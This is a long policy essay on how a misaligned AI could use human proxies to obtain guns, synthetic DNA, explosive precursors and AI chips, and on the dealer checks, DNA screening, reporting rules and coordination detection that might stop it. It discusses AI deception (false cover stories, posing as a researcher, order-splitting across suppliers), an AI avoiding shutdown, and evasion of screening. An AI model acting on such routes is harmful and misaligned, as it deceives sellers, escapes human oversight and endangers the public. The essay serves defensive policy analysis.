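When someone buys a gun from a licensed dealer in the United States, the sale goes as follows:

1. The buyer shows photo identification and fills in Form 4473, which asks for personal details and whether the buyer is the "actual transferee/buyer" of the gun.
2. The dealer contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or a state equivalent, to find out whether the law bars this buyer, for example because of a felony conviction.
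3. If nothing bars the buyer, the dealer can hand over the gun. The dealer keeps a record of the sale.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, sets out these duties in *Introduction and Methodology*, the first part of a 2024 volume on gun trafficking. Sorenson and Vittes (2003), in *Buying a handgun for someone else*, point out that the law requires a background check of the purchaser but not of the end user. The check establishes who is at the counter and whether that person has a disqualifying record. The buyer states on a form whether the gun is for someone else, and the dealer mostly has to take the buyer's word for it.

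Federal law also requires only licensed dealers, not private sellers, to run the check. In 2009, only 15 states regulated sales by all private sellers, according to Medical Xpress (2009). In much of the country, no one runs another check when the proxy hands over the gun.

### When buying for someone else is a crime

Anyone eligible to buy a gun may buy one as a gift. Until 2022 no federal law specifically made straw purchases a crime, so prosecutors charged the buyer with lying on the purchase form.

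In the leading case, *Abramski v. United States* (2014), Bruce Abramski bought a handgun for his uncle, who could legally have bought it himself. Abramski stated on Form 4473 that he was the actual buyer, although the form warned that a straw purchaser was not the actual buyer. He argued that such arrangements don't matter under federal law as long as the person at the counter is eligible to buy a gun. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that his false answer was material to the lawfulness of the sale. MPR News' *Supreme Court rules on 'straw purchaser' law* (2014) reports that the government had argued that Abramski's reading would make it harder to trace crime guns and to keep weapons from people who may not buy them.

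Four of the nine justices dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the statute doesn't treat the first buyer as a mere front when guns change hands in other ways. He had a point, since someone who buys a gun for himself and sells it to his uncle a month later has done much the same thing as a straw buyer, except for his intention when he bought it.

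In June 2022 Congress made straw purchasing a separate offence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024), it covers buying a gun for someone who is barred from having one, who plans to use it in a felony, a federal crime of terrorism or a drug trafficking crime, or who plans to pass it to a person in either group. The buyer must know this or have reasonable cause to believe it. Under the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms*, the maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the gun will be used in such a crime. Abramski would not have committed this offence, because his uncle was eligible to have a gun and planned no crime.

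The difference matters when the buyer has been deceived. Suppose an AI pays a man to buy a rifle and claims to be a collector who is too busy to visit the shop. The man may have no reason to suspect a felony, in which case the 2022 offence doesn't apply to him. But he knows the rifle isn't for him, so his answer on the form is a lie, and the older law punishes him for hiding that he is a proxy, whoever the principal is. However, both laws were written with human principals in mind, and a prosecutor might have to persuade a court that an AI counts as another person.

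### How often straw purchasers turn up

ATF asked the lead agents on its trafficking cases how the guns had reached the illegal market. Its *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* covers 9,708 investigations that agents opened between 2017 and 2021 and had closed by March 2023. The agents identified at least one route in 8,373 of them.

| Route to the illegal market | Investigations | Share | Average guns per investigation |
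|---|---|---|---|
| Private person dealing without a licence | 3,404 | 40.7% | 20.1 |
| Straw purchaser or straw purchasing ring | 3,305 | 39.5% | 11.4 |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 1,452 | 17.3% | 13.9 |
| Theft from a private person | 664 | 7.9% | 14.0 |
| Trafficking by a licensed dealer | 136 | 1.6% | 57.3 |

An investigation can appear in more than one row. In a 1999 ATF study, straw purchasers accounted for 50.9% of the cases involving young people, according to Hausman. Those cases were a narrower group, so the two figures don't show a decline.

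The guns that straw purchasers buy are often used violently. Of the investigations in which agents knew of a straw purchaser, 24% involved a gun used in a shooting, compared with 15% of all investigations.

The traffickers and end users in these deals tend to have different criminal backgrounds. Of the end users whose background ATF knew, 60% had a felony conviction, while 37% of traffickers across all routes had no known criminal activity. Women made up 16% of traffickers, and 72% of those women were straw purchasers.

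These figures cover only the cases that ATF pursued, which may not resemble the illegal market as a whole. In surveys from the 1990s, between 12% and 19% of state prisoners serving time for gun crimes, and 19% of federal ones, had bought their gun themselves from a dealer or pawnshop. The large majority got theirs some other way, and nobody knows how many of those guns had passed through a straw purchaser.

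Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimates that traffickers will have moved 1.27 million guns between 2017 and the end of 2026, or about 127,000 a year. ATF's investigations documented about 46,000 a year. If the estimate is even roughly right, most trafficked guns never appear in an investigation.

### Asking dealers over the telephone

A dealer who suspects a straw purchase can refuse to sell. Sorenson and Vittes tested whether dealers do refuse by having interviewers telephone 120 handgun dealers, six in each of 20 large American cities. Each dealer heard one of three stories, chosen at random. When callers said the gun was for themselves, 87.5% of dealers were willing to sell. When callers said it was a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, 70.8% were willing. When callers said the partner "needs" them to buy it, which would make the sale illegal, 52.5% were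 willing. Interviewers also told 20 dealers that the partner was not allowed to buy a gun, and four still agreed to sell.

One dealer in eight refused a customer who wanted the gun for himself, so some of the refusals had nothing to do with the proxy. Some dealers may also have misunderstood an unclear request and thought the gun was a gift.

In a similar test in California in 2005, two women telephoned licensed dealers and said that a boyfriend had asked them to buy a gun he had chosen. Of the 149 dealers who gave an answer, 30 (20%) agreed, 104 refused, and most of the rest gave mixed replies. Fourteen of the 30 warned the caller that she would be responsible for whatever her boyfriend did with the gun. This test met the same difficulty as the earlier one, because many dealers thought the purchase was a gift, although the script tried to rule that out.

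California regulates its dealers unusually strictly, which may explain part of the gap between 20% and 52.5%. The odds that a dealer agreed were also about four times as high when one woman called as when the other did, and the researchers suspected that dealers thought the second sounded too young. Pawnbrokers agreed more often than other dealers. The dealers who agreed did not sell more guns that police later traced, so the calls were a poor way to find the shops that supply criminals.

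Both experiments probably overstate how well a dealer's judgement protects against proxies, because the callers announced that they were buying for someone else. A few of the Californian dealers who refused said the problem was that the caller had told them, and that they would overlook it if she came to the shop. A careful proxy says nothing, so the dealer can judge only by the customer's behaviour. Even so, dealers reported that attempts to buy guns illegally were common in a 2011 mail survey by Garen Wintemute, a physician at the University of California, Davis, according to HealthDay's *Survey Finds Illegal Firearm Purchases, Thefts Are Common*. Only 36.9% of the 1,601 dealers replied, and those who did may be more conscientious than the others.

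### One shop in Milwaukee

Until May 1999, one gun shop in Milwaukee sold more than half of the guns that police there took from criminals soon after the guns were sold at retail. On 9 May a local newspaper reported that the shop sold more crime guns than any other in the country. The next day the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured.

Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices*, counted the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, before and after a shop stopped selling one type of gun, and compared Milwaukee with three other cities. Recoveries of recently sold guns of that type fell by 96%. Recoveries of all recently sold guns from the shop fell by 73%, and the city's total fell by 44%.

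The last two figures are consistent. If the shop had supplied 60% of these guns, a 73% fall in the number it supplied would cut the city's total by 44% (0.6 × 0.73) with no change anywhere else. Its share may have been lower, but there is little sign that straw purchasers switched to another dealer. The shop stopped stocking the product that the proxies wanted, but did not check its customers more carefully.

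The reason the supply of guns fell is less clear. The newspaper report may have frightened off straw purchasers or drawn the police to the shop, and either could have reduced sales to criminals regardless of what the shop stocked. The comparison cities can rule out a national trend but not a shock that hit only Milwaukee. The measure also leaves out older guns, so a criminal who switched to a second-hand gun from a private seller would look like a success.

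Police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary ran undercover stings against dealers they suspected of illegal sales, and the cities sued some of them. In Chicago the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46%, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 59%. In Detroit it fell gradually, and in Gary it did not change significantly. Since the stings, the lawsuits and the publicity happened at the same time, the study can't separate their effects.

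### Regulating dealers and licensing buyers

A 2009 study by the Milwaukee researchers compared 54 cities. According to Medical Xpress, the study counted a gun as trafficked if, within a year of its purchase, police recovered it from someone other than the legal buyer. In-state trafficking was 64% lower in states that strictly regulated and supervised dealers, according to Everytown's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*.

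This comparison is weaker evidence than the Milwaukee study because it doesn't follow any city through a change in the law. States with strict rules differ from the others in many ways, including how many people own guns. The measure also misses guns bought in other states. ATF reports that between 2019 and 2023, police in Washington, DC and seven states from Maryland to Massachusetts recovered 57,282 crime guns that had come from Pennsylvania, Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia and Florida. Strict rules in one state can push a proxy to buy in another. An AI hiring over the internet could choose a helper who already lives in a state with looser rules.

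Some states also require a licence to buy a gun. The applicant has to pass a background check, and some of these states also require safety training. A straw purchaser with a clean record will get the licence, but has to spend more time and deal with an official before making any money. States with such licences often have other strict gun laws and fewer guns, so simple comparisons between states exaggerate the licence's effect.

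Inspectors could instead concentrate on the worst shops. In 1998, 1.2% of dealers accounted for 57% of the guns that ATF traced. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* warns that figures like this ignore how much each dealer sells. In its own data, 10% of dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for sales. Some dealers still stand out after adjusting for sales. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* found that each extra percentage point of a dealer's customers who failed the background check was associated with a 6% higher risk that police would recover a gun sold by that dealer within a year. A shop that attracts people who fail the check may also attract people who send someone else to buy for them. Yet ATF audits only an estimated 12% to 40% of dealers in any five years, and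 most of those who break the rules keep their licences, according to *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens*.

The gun industry disputes the emphasis on dealers. Keane bases his argument in *ATF Gun Trafficking Report Accidentally Concludes, Gun Shops Are NOT The Problem* on the 136 cases (1.6%) in which a dealer was the trafficker. He is right that corrupt dealers are rare in ATF's recent cases, but the figure leaves out dealers who carelessly sell to straw purchasers. Those sales fall in the 39.5%. In the investigations behind ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000), corrupt dealers figured in only 9% of cases but were linked to nearly half of the trafficked guns.

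Much of the research on dealers comes from a small group of authors. Webster's *Expert Report* (2023), written for a lawsuit, lists both the 54-city comparison and the work on stings. Independent replications would make the results more convincing.

### What the check achieves against a clean buyer

A background check can't stop a buyer with a clean record, whatever they intend to do with the gun. It still makes the purchase harder for someone who needs a proxy, because they have to find a willing person and trust them with the money. The proxy also takes a risk by signing a false declaration under their own name.

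The sale leaves a record that police can use later. When they recover a gun, ATF can use its serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail sale, where the dealer's file has the buyer's name. In a straw purchase, that name is the proxy's. Police then have to get the proxy to say who the gun was for.

Tracing often fails before that point. In the 2017–2021 investigations, police recovered 96,811 trafficked items, but only 19,674 had enough information for a trace. Many of the rest were silencers, conversion devices and home-made guns without serial numbers. ATF traced 12,313 guns to a buyer. Of those for which it could work out the time since the sale, police had recovered 39% within a year.

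The risk of a trace rises with every gun the proxy buys. Suppose that each gun has a 2% chance of leading police to its buyer within a year. A proxy who buys one gun has a 2% chance of a visit, but for one who buys 11, about the average in ATF's straw-purchase cases, it is

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

An organiser can spread the purchases over 11 proxies so that police have only a 2% chance (an illustrative figure) of reaching each one. The chance that they reach at least one is still 20%, and 11 people know something about the scheme. Dealers also have to report multiple handgun sales, so a proxy who buys several at once attracts attention before any of the guns turns up at a crime.

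Punishment is less certain than the maximum sentences suggest. ATF referred someone for prosecution in only 35% of its trafficking investigations. Of the 5,820 people whose cases it could follow, prosecutors indicted 74%, and courts convicted 92% of those. The most common prison sentence was two years or less. All these cases began before the 2022 offence was created, so they can't show whether the threat of a 15-year sentence deters anyone.

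### An AI in place of the real buyer

Straw purchasers often know the person they buy for. When ATF surveyed its agents for the 2000 report, it asked how the straw purchaser knew the trafficker. The possible answers included "friend", "intimate" and "relative", alongside people paid in money or drugs. A straw purchaser can therefore often give the police a name and perhaps an address. Someone hired online by an AI could give them a username and a payment address, as the Telegram recruits could.

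The personal tie also helps the organiser. A man who asks his girlfriend to buy a gun doesn't need escrow, and she is less likely to report him than a stranger would be. An AI lacks this advantage unless it has a devoted user, as some of the chatbots on Reddit do.

Prison cannot deter the AI. In gun cases, the law can punish both the proxy and the person the gun is for. The charge ATF recommended most often, for 26% of the people it referred, was possession of a gun by a convicted felon. When the proxy works for an AI, only the proxy faces a sentence. Higher penalties would then work only by making helpers scarcer or more expensive, as with rented accounts. An AI may want to avoid discovery, since its developer could shut it down, but a proxy who never knew who the client was can do little to expose it.

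Guns are also unusually easy to trace. They carry serial numbers, new ones come mostly through licensed dealers, and criminals leave them where police find them. Few of the things an AI might want a helper to buy have all these features. Someone who rents a server for somebody else usually doesn't sign a declaration that it is for their own use, so they haven't lied. A hosting company could ask about this in its contract and close the accounts of customers who answered falsely. But legislators would have to make the lie a crime before those customers faced the risk that Abramski took when he signed Form 4473.

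## Screening what dangerous goods are for, as well as who buys them

End-use screening checks whether an order makes sense for the buyer, as well as who the buyer is. A gun dealer learns little from the order itself, because many people with clean records buy rifles for ordinary reasons, but sellers of more specialised goods can learn more. If a retired accountant with a clean record asks for a gene from a dangerous virus, the seller can ask why he needs it.

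Asking what dangerous goods are for can catch a proxy who passes an identity check. A helper can lend an AI a real name, but few helpers have a laboratory or data centre that would explain the purchase.

| Who places the order | Who is the buyer? | Does the order make sense for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no link to the field, hired online | Passes | Fails, if the seller asks |
| A company registered last month to make the purchase | Passes | Fails, if the seller looks for premises and past work |
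| An employee of a genuine laboratory who believes a false story | Passes | Passes |

In the last case, an AI might pose as a visiting researcher and ask a technician to add an item to the laboratory's next order. The laboratory has bought similar items for years and the technician answers every question honestly, so the seller could investigate thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Only a colleague who knows that no such visitor exists could stop the order.

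### Synthetic DNA

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the molecule by post. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how careful suppliers, including his own company, handle these orders:

1. The supplier checks the customer.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
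3. If the software finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use.
4. The supplier makes the DNA or turns the order down.

Staff look closely at a buyer's purpose only after the software has flagged something, so the check on purpose depends on what the software catches. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that some test sequences had got past the software, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four tools after such fixes. Two reliably recognised dangerous sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and the other two improved after an upgrade.

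American screening policy has changed repeatedly. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023, and then made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The resulting 2024 framework asked suppliers to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a stricter standard to follow on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. As of 2 October 2026, the guidance suppliers needed for the stricter standard had still not appeared (Ram, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2026).

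The replacement came on 5 November, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
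- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers with trial orders, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules come fully into force in October 2027.

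The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An AI would probably choose a helper among them, unless it needed the cover of a university. Suppliers that also sell to customers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack warns that a company that skips screening may win orders that careful companies turn down. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*.

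*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity researchers quoted by Science cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers may offer to replace or buy them back but don't have to.

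Other countries are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would put legal duties on sellers of risky biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, and argues that a buyer refused in one country could turn to a laxer one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to adopt American standards. That should work for suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories, but the others would have no incentive to adopt those standards.

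### Chemicals that can be made into explosives

Some chemicals with everyday uses in cleaning, farming and hobbies can also be made into explosives. Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, as European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) recounts. The EU first restricted sales of such chemicals in 2013. Regulation 2019/1148, which replaced those rules in February 2021, works as follows:

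1. A member of the public can't buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, except in countries that issue licences.
2. A business can buy them, but must show who it is, what trade it is in and what it wants them for.
3. The seller looks for signs that something is wrong, such as a customer who can't explain the use, wants an unusual quantity or insists on an unusual way to pay.
4. The seller may refuse a suspicious sale and must report it to a national contact point within 24 hours, according to the European Parliament.

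Online marketplaces have the same duty to report. The contact points must be available day and night, so the police can learn of a buyer before that person tries many other shops.

Countries have chosen different rules. In the Commission's list of 28 states (the EU's members and Norway), 17 ban public sales and eight license sales of at least some of the chemicals. The list names only the national law for the other three. In a country that issues licences, a licence-holder could act as a proxy, like a straw purchaser of guns. Where public sales are banned, the proxy would need to have a business.

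A review of the 2013 rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives found that less of these chemicals reached the public and that suppliers had reported no significant disruption or losses, according to the European Parliament. Member states also received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts, which could mean that sellers had become more alert or that more people were trying to buy. The European Commission nevertheless proposed tighter rules because people were still making explosives from these chemicals. In its 2024 guidelines for the new regulation, it calls the threat high and still evolving (European Commission (2024)). The Commission adopted a monitoring programme in 2020 and has been evaluating the regulation since, but its public page gives no totals for reports or refusals and no results from test purchases, so outsiders can't tell how often sellers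 spot a suspicious buyer.

Purpose checks, like identity checks, can fail when the buyer doesn't know what the goods are really for, as the Manchester case shows. The jury at Hashem Abedi's trial in 2020 heard that he and his brother had asked relatives and friends to order chemicals for them, giving innocent explanations. Those buyers had no attack plan to conceal. The present regulation requires more of sellers than the rules then in force, and sellers should now turn away a private buyer in a country with a ban, but a small business owner doing a favour for a cousin might still be able to buy the chemicals.

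A report is also useless unless somebody acts on it. Before Anders Behring Breivik's 2011 attacks in Norway, customs officers passed his name to the security service because of a small purchase of chemicals from abroad. An official inquiry later criticised the service for failing to follow this up. Breivik had also registered a farming business, which made his large purchases of fertiliser look ordinary.

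The United States instead concentrated on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites, about 3,200 in the program's last years, to protect their chemicals against theft and diversion. Sites had to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, and those whose chemicals could be stolen for weapons had to consider whom they were selling to. The agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that more than a third of its inspections found at least one security gap.

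Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so the agency could no longer inspect sites, require security plans or screen new employees. The lapse affects the risk from insiders more than the risk from buyers. Before it, someone recruited by an AI who applied for a job at such a site would have been checked against a watchlist, though a helper with no record would have passed. The loss of inspections probably matters more, since locks and stock counts work against thieves whether or not they have a record.

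### AI chips sold through intermediaries

Export controls govern where goods go as well as who buys them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, though the list of chips covered has changed several times. An exporter compares the buyer with lists of banned parties and may ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what. The Commerce Department also publishes warning signs, such as a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer who turns down installation and training that customers normally want, or a shipping agent's address given as the final destination. An exporter who sees such a sign has to resolve it before shipping.

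Smugglers have still moved chips in large numbers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. That range spans more than a factor of ten, even though the chips are expensive, come from a few manufacturers, and are of close interest to two governments. The think tank also noted that the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which many diverted chips pass through.

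Prosecutors have described how smugglers get chips past export controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texan businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over a scheme that used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, chips worth at least $160 million. In a related case, the department said that buyers had used straw purchasers and intermediaries who claimed the chips were for customers in America or in countries that needed no licence. Warehouse workers then replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented company.

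A Florida case from the previous month is a better test of the question about fit. Prosecutors said the defendants had bought chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. An estate agent that wants hundreds of AI chips is the kind of mismatch the warning signs describe. According to the indictment, 400 chips reached China before law enforcement stopped two later shipments. Apparently, someone in the supply chain didn't ask why a property company wanted the chips, or accepted a poor answer.

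Sellers check their direct customers and mostly rely on them for the rest of the chain. Each intermediary can give a true name but a false destination. Unlike DNA or chemicals, a chip can in principle report its position after delivery, and in May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on controlled chips. These checks would make it possible to verify an end-user statement later, at least for chips that stay connected.

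Chips are useful to a misaligned AI because it could run on them, and it has an easier task than the smugglers. Export controls cover chips that cross the border, so if an American helper buys a few servers for use in America, the sale needs no licence or end-user statement. A start-up that buys a few dozen chips looks normal, as Karnofsky's small quantitative finance firm would. The measured failures therefore come from a harder case than the one an AI would choose, and are weak evidence of how sellers would treat a modest domestic order.

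### Refusing an order and reporting it

A seller who refuses a suspicious order without telling anyone leaves the buyer free to try the next seller. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has set 2030 targets for more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The present rates are presumably lower.

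Suppose the world reaches both targets, with the 90% applying to the suppliers that screen. A dangerous order sent to a supplier chosen at random then has a chance of

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of being caught. If suppliers only refuse, the buyer keeps trying and succeeds after 1/0.28, or about 3.6, attempts on average. If every refusal also leads to a report that the police act on at once, the buyer gets the goods unnoticed only when the first attempt succeeds, which happens 28% of the time.

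The same screening therefore delays persistent buyers in one case and stops most of them in the other. This supports the European rule on explosives, which lets sellers choose whether to refuse a suspicious order but requires them to report it. The new American policy on DNA also requires reports, and verified screeners will send flagged orders straight to federal authorities such as the FBI. Monrad and colleagues now consider ways of reporting signs of misuse to the police an increasingly crucial complement to refusals.

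Reporting a suspicious purchase to the police hinders an AI less than a human buyer, because the police would visit the AI's helper and the AI could try again with another. Reports should still help to expose the AI if the helpers who are questioned describe the same sort of client.

### Orders split between sellers

A buyer can also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole, as an AI could with the four errands for the birthday lunch. In the Science report that 王 relays, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considers this a weakness of the new American policy. Gammack adds that AI can help someone divide a worrying design into parts that each look harmless. Monrad and colleagues conclude that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and they are working on ways to screen ever shorter fragments.

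Sellers could share their orders. Suppose a share *s* of all suppliers put their orders into a common pool, and a buyer sends *m* parts to *m* suppliers chosen at random from a large market. The chance that the pool contains at least two of the parts is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m* − *m s* (1 − *s*)^(*m* − 1)

If a buyer splits a purchase into four parts, the chance that at least two are bought from participating suppliers is about 97% if 80% of suppliers take part, and 35% if 30% do. These are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the suppliers may not recognise that the parts belong together. They also assume that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers take part. A buyer who does know can buy only from the others, even if 80% take part.

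Monrad and colleagues want "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with certification, because American researchers must know which suppliers are certified in order to obey the new policy. A public list also shows which suppliers are missing, although some of those may screen carefully. A law that covered every supplier would remove the conflict within one country.

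Checks on a pool of orders have to compare the goods as well as the buyers' names. Matching names is enough to catch one customer who orders all four parts, but if four helpers each order one part in their own name, only comparing the goods can show the connection. This is feasible for DNA, where software can test whether sequences fit together. It is much harder for chemicals, because thousands of unrelated people buy the same few products in the same week.

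Suppliers have good reasons to resist sharing, since they compete with one another and a customer's sequences may be unpublished research or a trade secret. A less intrusive method would use screening companies that serve many suppliers and already receive their orders. A screener could look for parts that fit together if its contracts allowed it to keep the orders, and encryption could let it compare sequences without reading those that match nothing. The new American policy requires screeners to report flagged orders, but a part that looks harmless won't be flagged. The eight-year records would at least let investigators reconstruct a split order once they knew about one of the parts.

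A parallel EU draft on drug precursors, approved by two committees of the European Parliament in November 2026, would require suppliers of some riskier chemicals to register above certain quantities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Such thresholds spare small traders some paperwork, but they work only if somebody adds up the small amounts. The draft would also make online marketplaces verify that sellers are authorised before a listing appears. This would not stop a buyer from acting for somebody else, because the check covers only sellers.

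### Resale and cover stories

Sellers usually don't know what happens to their goods after delivery. To address this, American guidance asks laboratories that pass on risky sequences to verify each recipient and record the transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The guidance depends on the honesty of the person handing over the material, and a paid helper won't follow it, although an inspector who finds material without a transfer record has a reason to ask questions. If a laboratory can copy or use up the goods, counting its stock won't show that some went elsewhere.

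End-use checks also depend on the customer's answers, which a capable AI can write. It can produce a research plan that fits the order, a website for the laboratory and patient replies to the supplier's queries. It can also supply a second person to confirm the story, as the Mythos 5 agent did on GitHub, and a human helper could read out its answers over the telephone. Questioning worked better when a liar needed years of training to sound like a biologist. How knowledgeable a customer's emails sound now mostly shows whether the customer has access to a good model.

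Suppliers can rely instead on evidence that takes time or money to create. They can call the institution on a number they found independently, look for publications and grants from before the request, or ask the institution's biosafety officer whether the project exists. An AI can't give a three-month-old company a ten-year purchase history. These checks take staff time, and 王 reports Esvelt's concern that the new policy will already add greatly to biosafety officers' work. They also disadvantage honest new buyers, who have no history either.

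### Delivery only to verified institutions

A stricter rule would let suppliers send the most dangerous goods only to institutions verified in advance, and only to the institution's own address. This would exclude nearly everyone an AI could hire on a gig platform. The AI would need a helper who works at one of these institutions. Such people are scarce, have careers to lose and work beside colleagues who might notice an unfamiliar parcel. The rule would therefore lower the share of people who could help and raise the chance that somebody reports the AI's approach.

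Checking buyers against a list wouldn't stop the deceived technician, since her laboratory is on it. The institution would have to check requests internally, for example by having a second person who knows the project approve any flagged item. That person needs to ask the supposed visitor's host in person, because an email to the visitor would go to the AI. The American rule that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution gives universities a reason to supervise purchases, but it seems to apply more readily to buying from the wrong supplier than to buying for the wrong client.

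The burden of this screening would fall on community laboratories, small start-ups and researchers in countries with few recognised institutions. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their conditions for success, so they would presumably want a short list of restricted goods. A short list is sensible anyway, because most orders are harmless and slow approval for each would push buyers towards careless suppliers.

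Some verified institutions also run experiments for outside clients. These include contract research organisations and automated laboratories, where software can direct much of the work. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram, according to Hindustan Times. People still had to keep the equipment running. An AI that bought such a service wouldn't need to receive any material, and a DNA supplier would see an ordinary order from a laboratory it knew. Only the laboratory that accepts the work is in a position to ask the client what the experiment is for. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on such laboratory services, along with plasmids and live pathogens.

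## Detecting one hidden organiser behind many people

The four people who run errands for the birthday lunch are all real and have told the truth. An investigator would do better to check whether they act less independently than strangers would, since looking for a fake person among them would find nothing.

Investigators mostly look for five signals.

| Signal | What links the people | Innocent explanation |
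|---|---|---|
| Common funding | Their money comes from one account or wallet | They have the same employer |
| Synchronised timing | They act within minutes of each other | They are reacting to the same news |
| Reused wording | The same phrases recur in their posts or forms | They used the same template or share button |
| Shared devices | They log in from one phone, computer or connection | They live together or use the same library |
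| Tasks that fit together | Each does one part of a larger job | An ordinary firm has divided up its work |

A computer can search records for shared funding, timing, wording or devices. Timing and templates revealed that software was behind many RentAHuman postings, and a payment address can link every helper an AI pays from it. Recognising that separate tasks are parts of one job is harder, because someone needs an idea of what the finished job would be.

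### Similarity networks

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method for finding accounts that behave too much alike:

1. **Choose a trace.** The investigator guesses what a coordinated group would have in common, such as images, links or posting times, and drops accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. **Connect accounts to traces.** Each account gets a link to every image it posted, for example. Rare images can count for more than popular ones.
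3. **Connect accounts to each other.** The more their traces overlap, the stronger the link. The investigator usually keeps only the strongest links, such as the top 0.5%.
4. **Find the clusters.** Accounts that remain connected form a group, and a person inspects it.

The weighting matters because popular items link almost everybody. In a common version, an item that *n* of *N* accounts have shared gets the weight ln(*N*/*n*). The similarity of two accounts *a* and *b* is then

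sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ₐ*w*ᵦ / (‖*w*ₐ‖ ‖*w*ᵦ‖)

The sum runs over all items, with a zero for any item an account hasn't shared, and the denominator adjusts for how much each account shares. Suppose there are 10,000 accounts, and two of them have each shared two posts. They have one post in common, and 100 accounts shared each of the other two posts. If the common post is a celebrity's, shared by 5,000 accounts, the similarity is 0.02. If only four accounts shared it, the similarity is 0.74.

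Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five Twitter datasets. Among 2,945 accounts that posted pictures about the Hong Kong protests, it found three clusters with 315 accounts, some for the protesters and some against. Around the 2018 American midterm elections, it found 1,809 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags on the same day.

The most encouraging result for a search for human helpers is that the method doesn't need accounts to be fake. The researchers could run a bot detector on three of the five sets, and in two of these it scored most of the coordinated accounts as human.

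This method also doesn't show why accounts are coordinated. The largest cluster on one day before the midterms had 404 accounts, which had all posted through an app that tweeted at President Trump about deaths from gun violence. They had one organiser, but a campaign for stricter gun laws is legal. Pacheco and colleagues checked clusters by hand to see how many accounts really were coordinated, but they couldn't count the groups they missed because nobody had a list of all the coordinated groups on Twitter.

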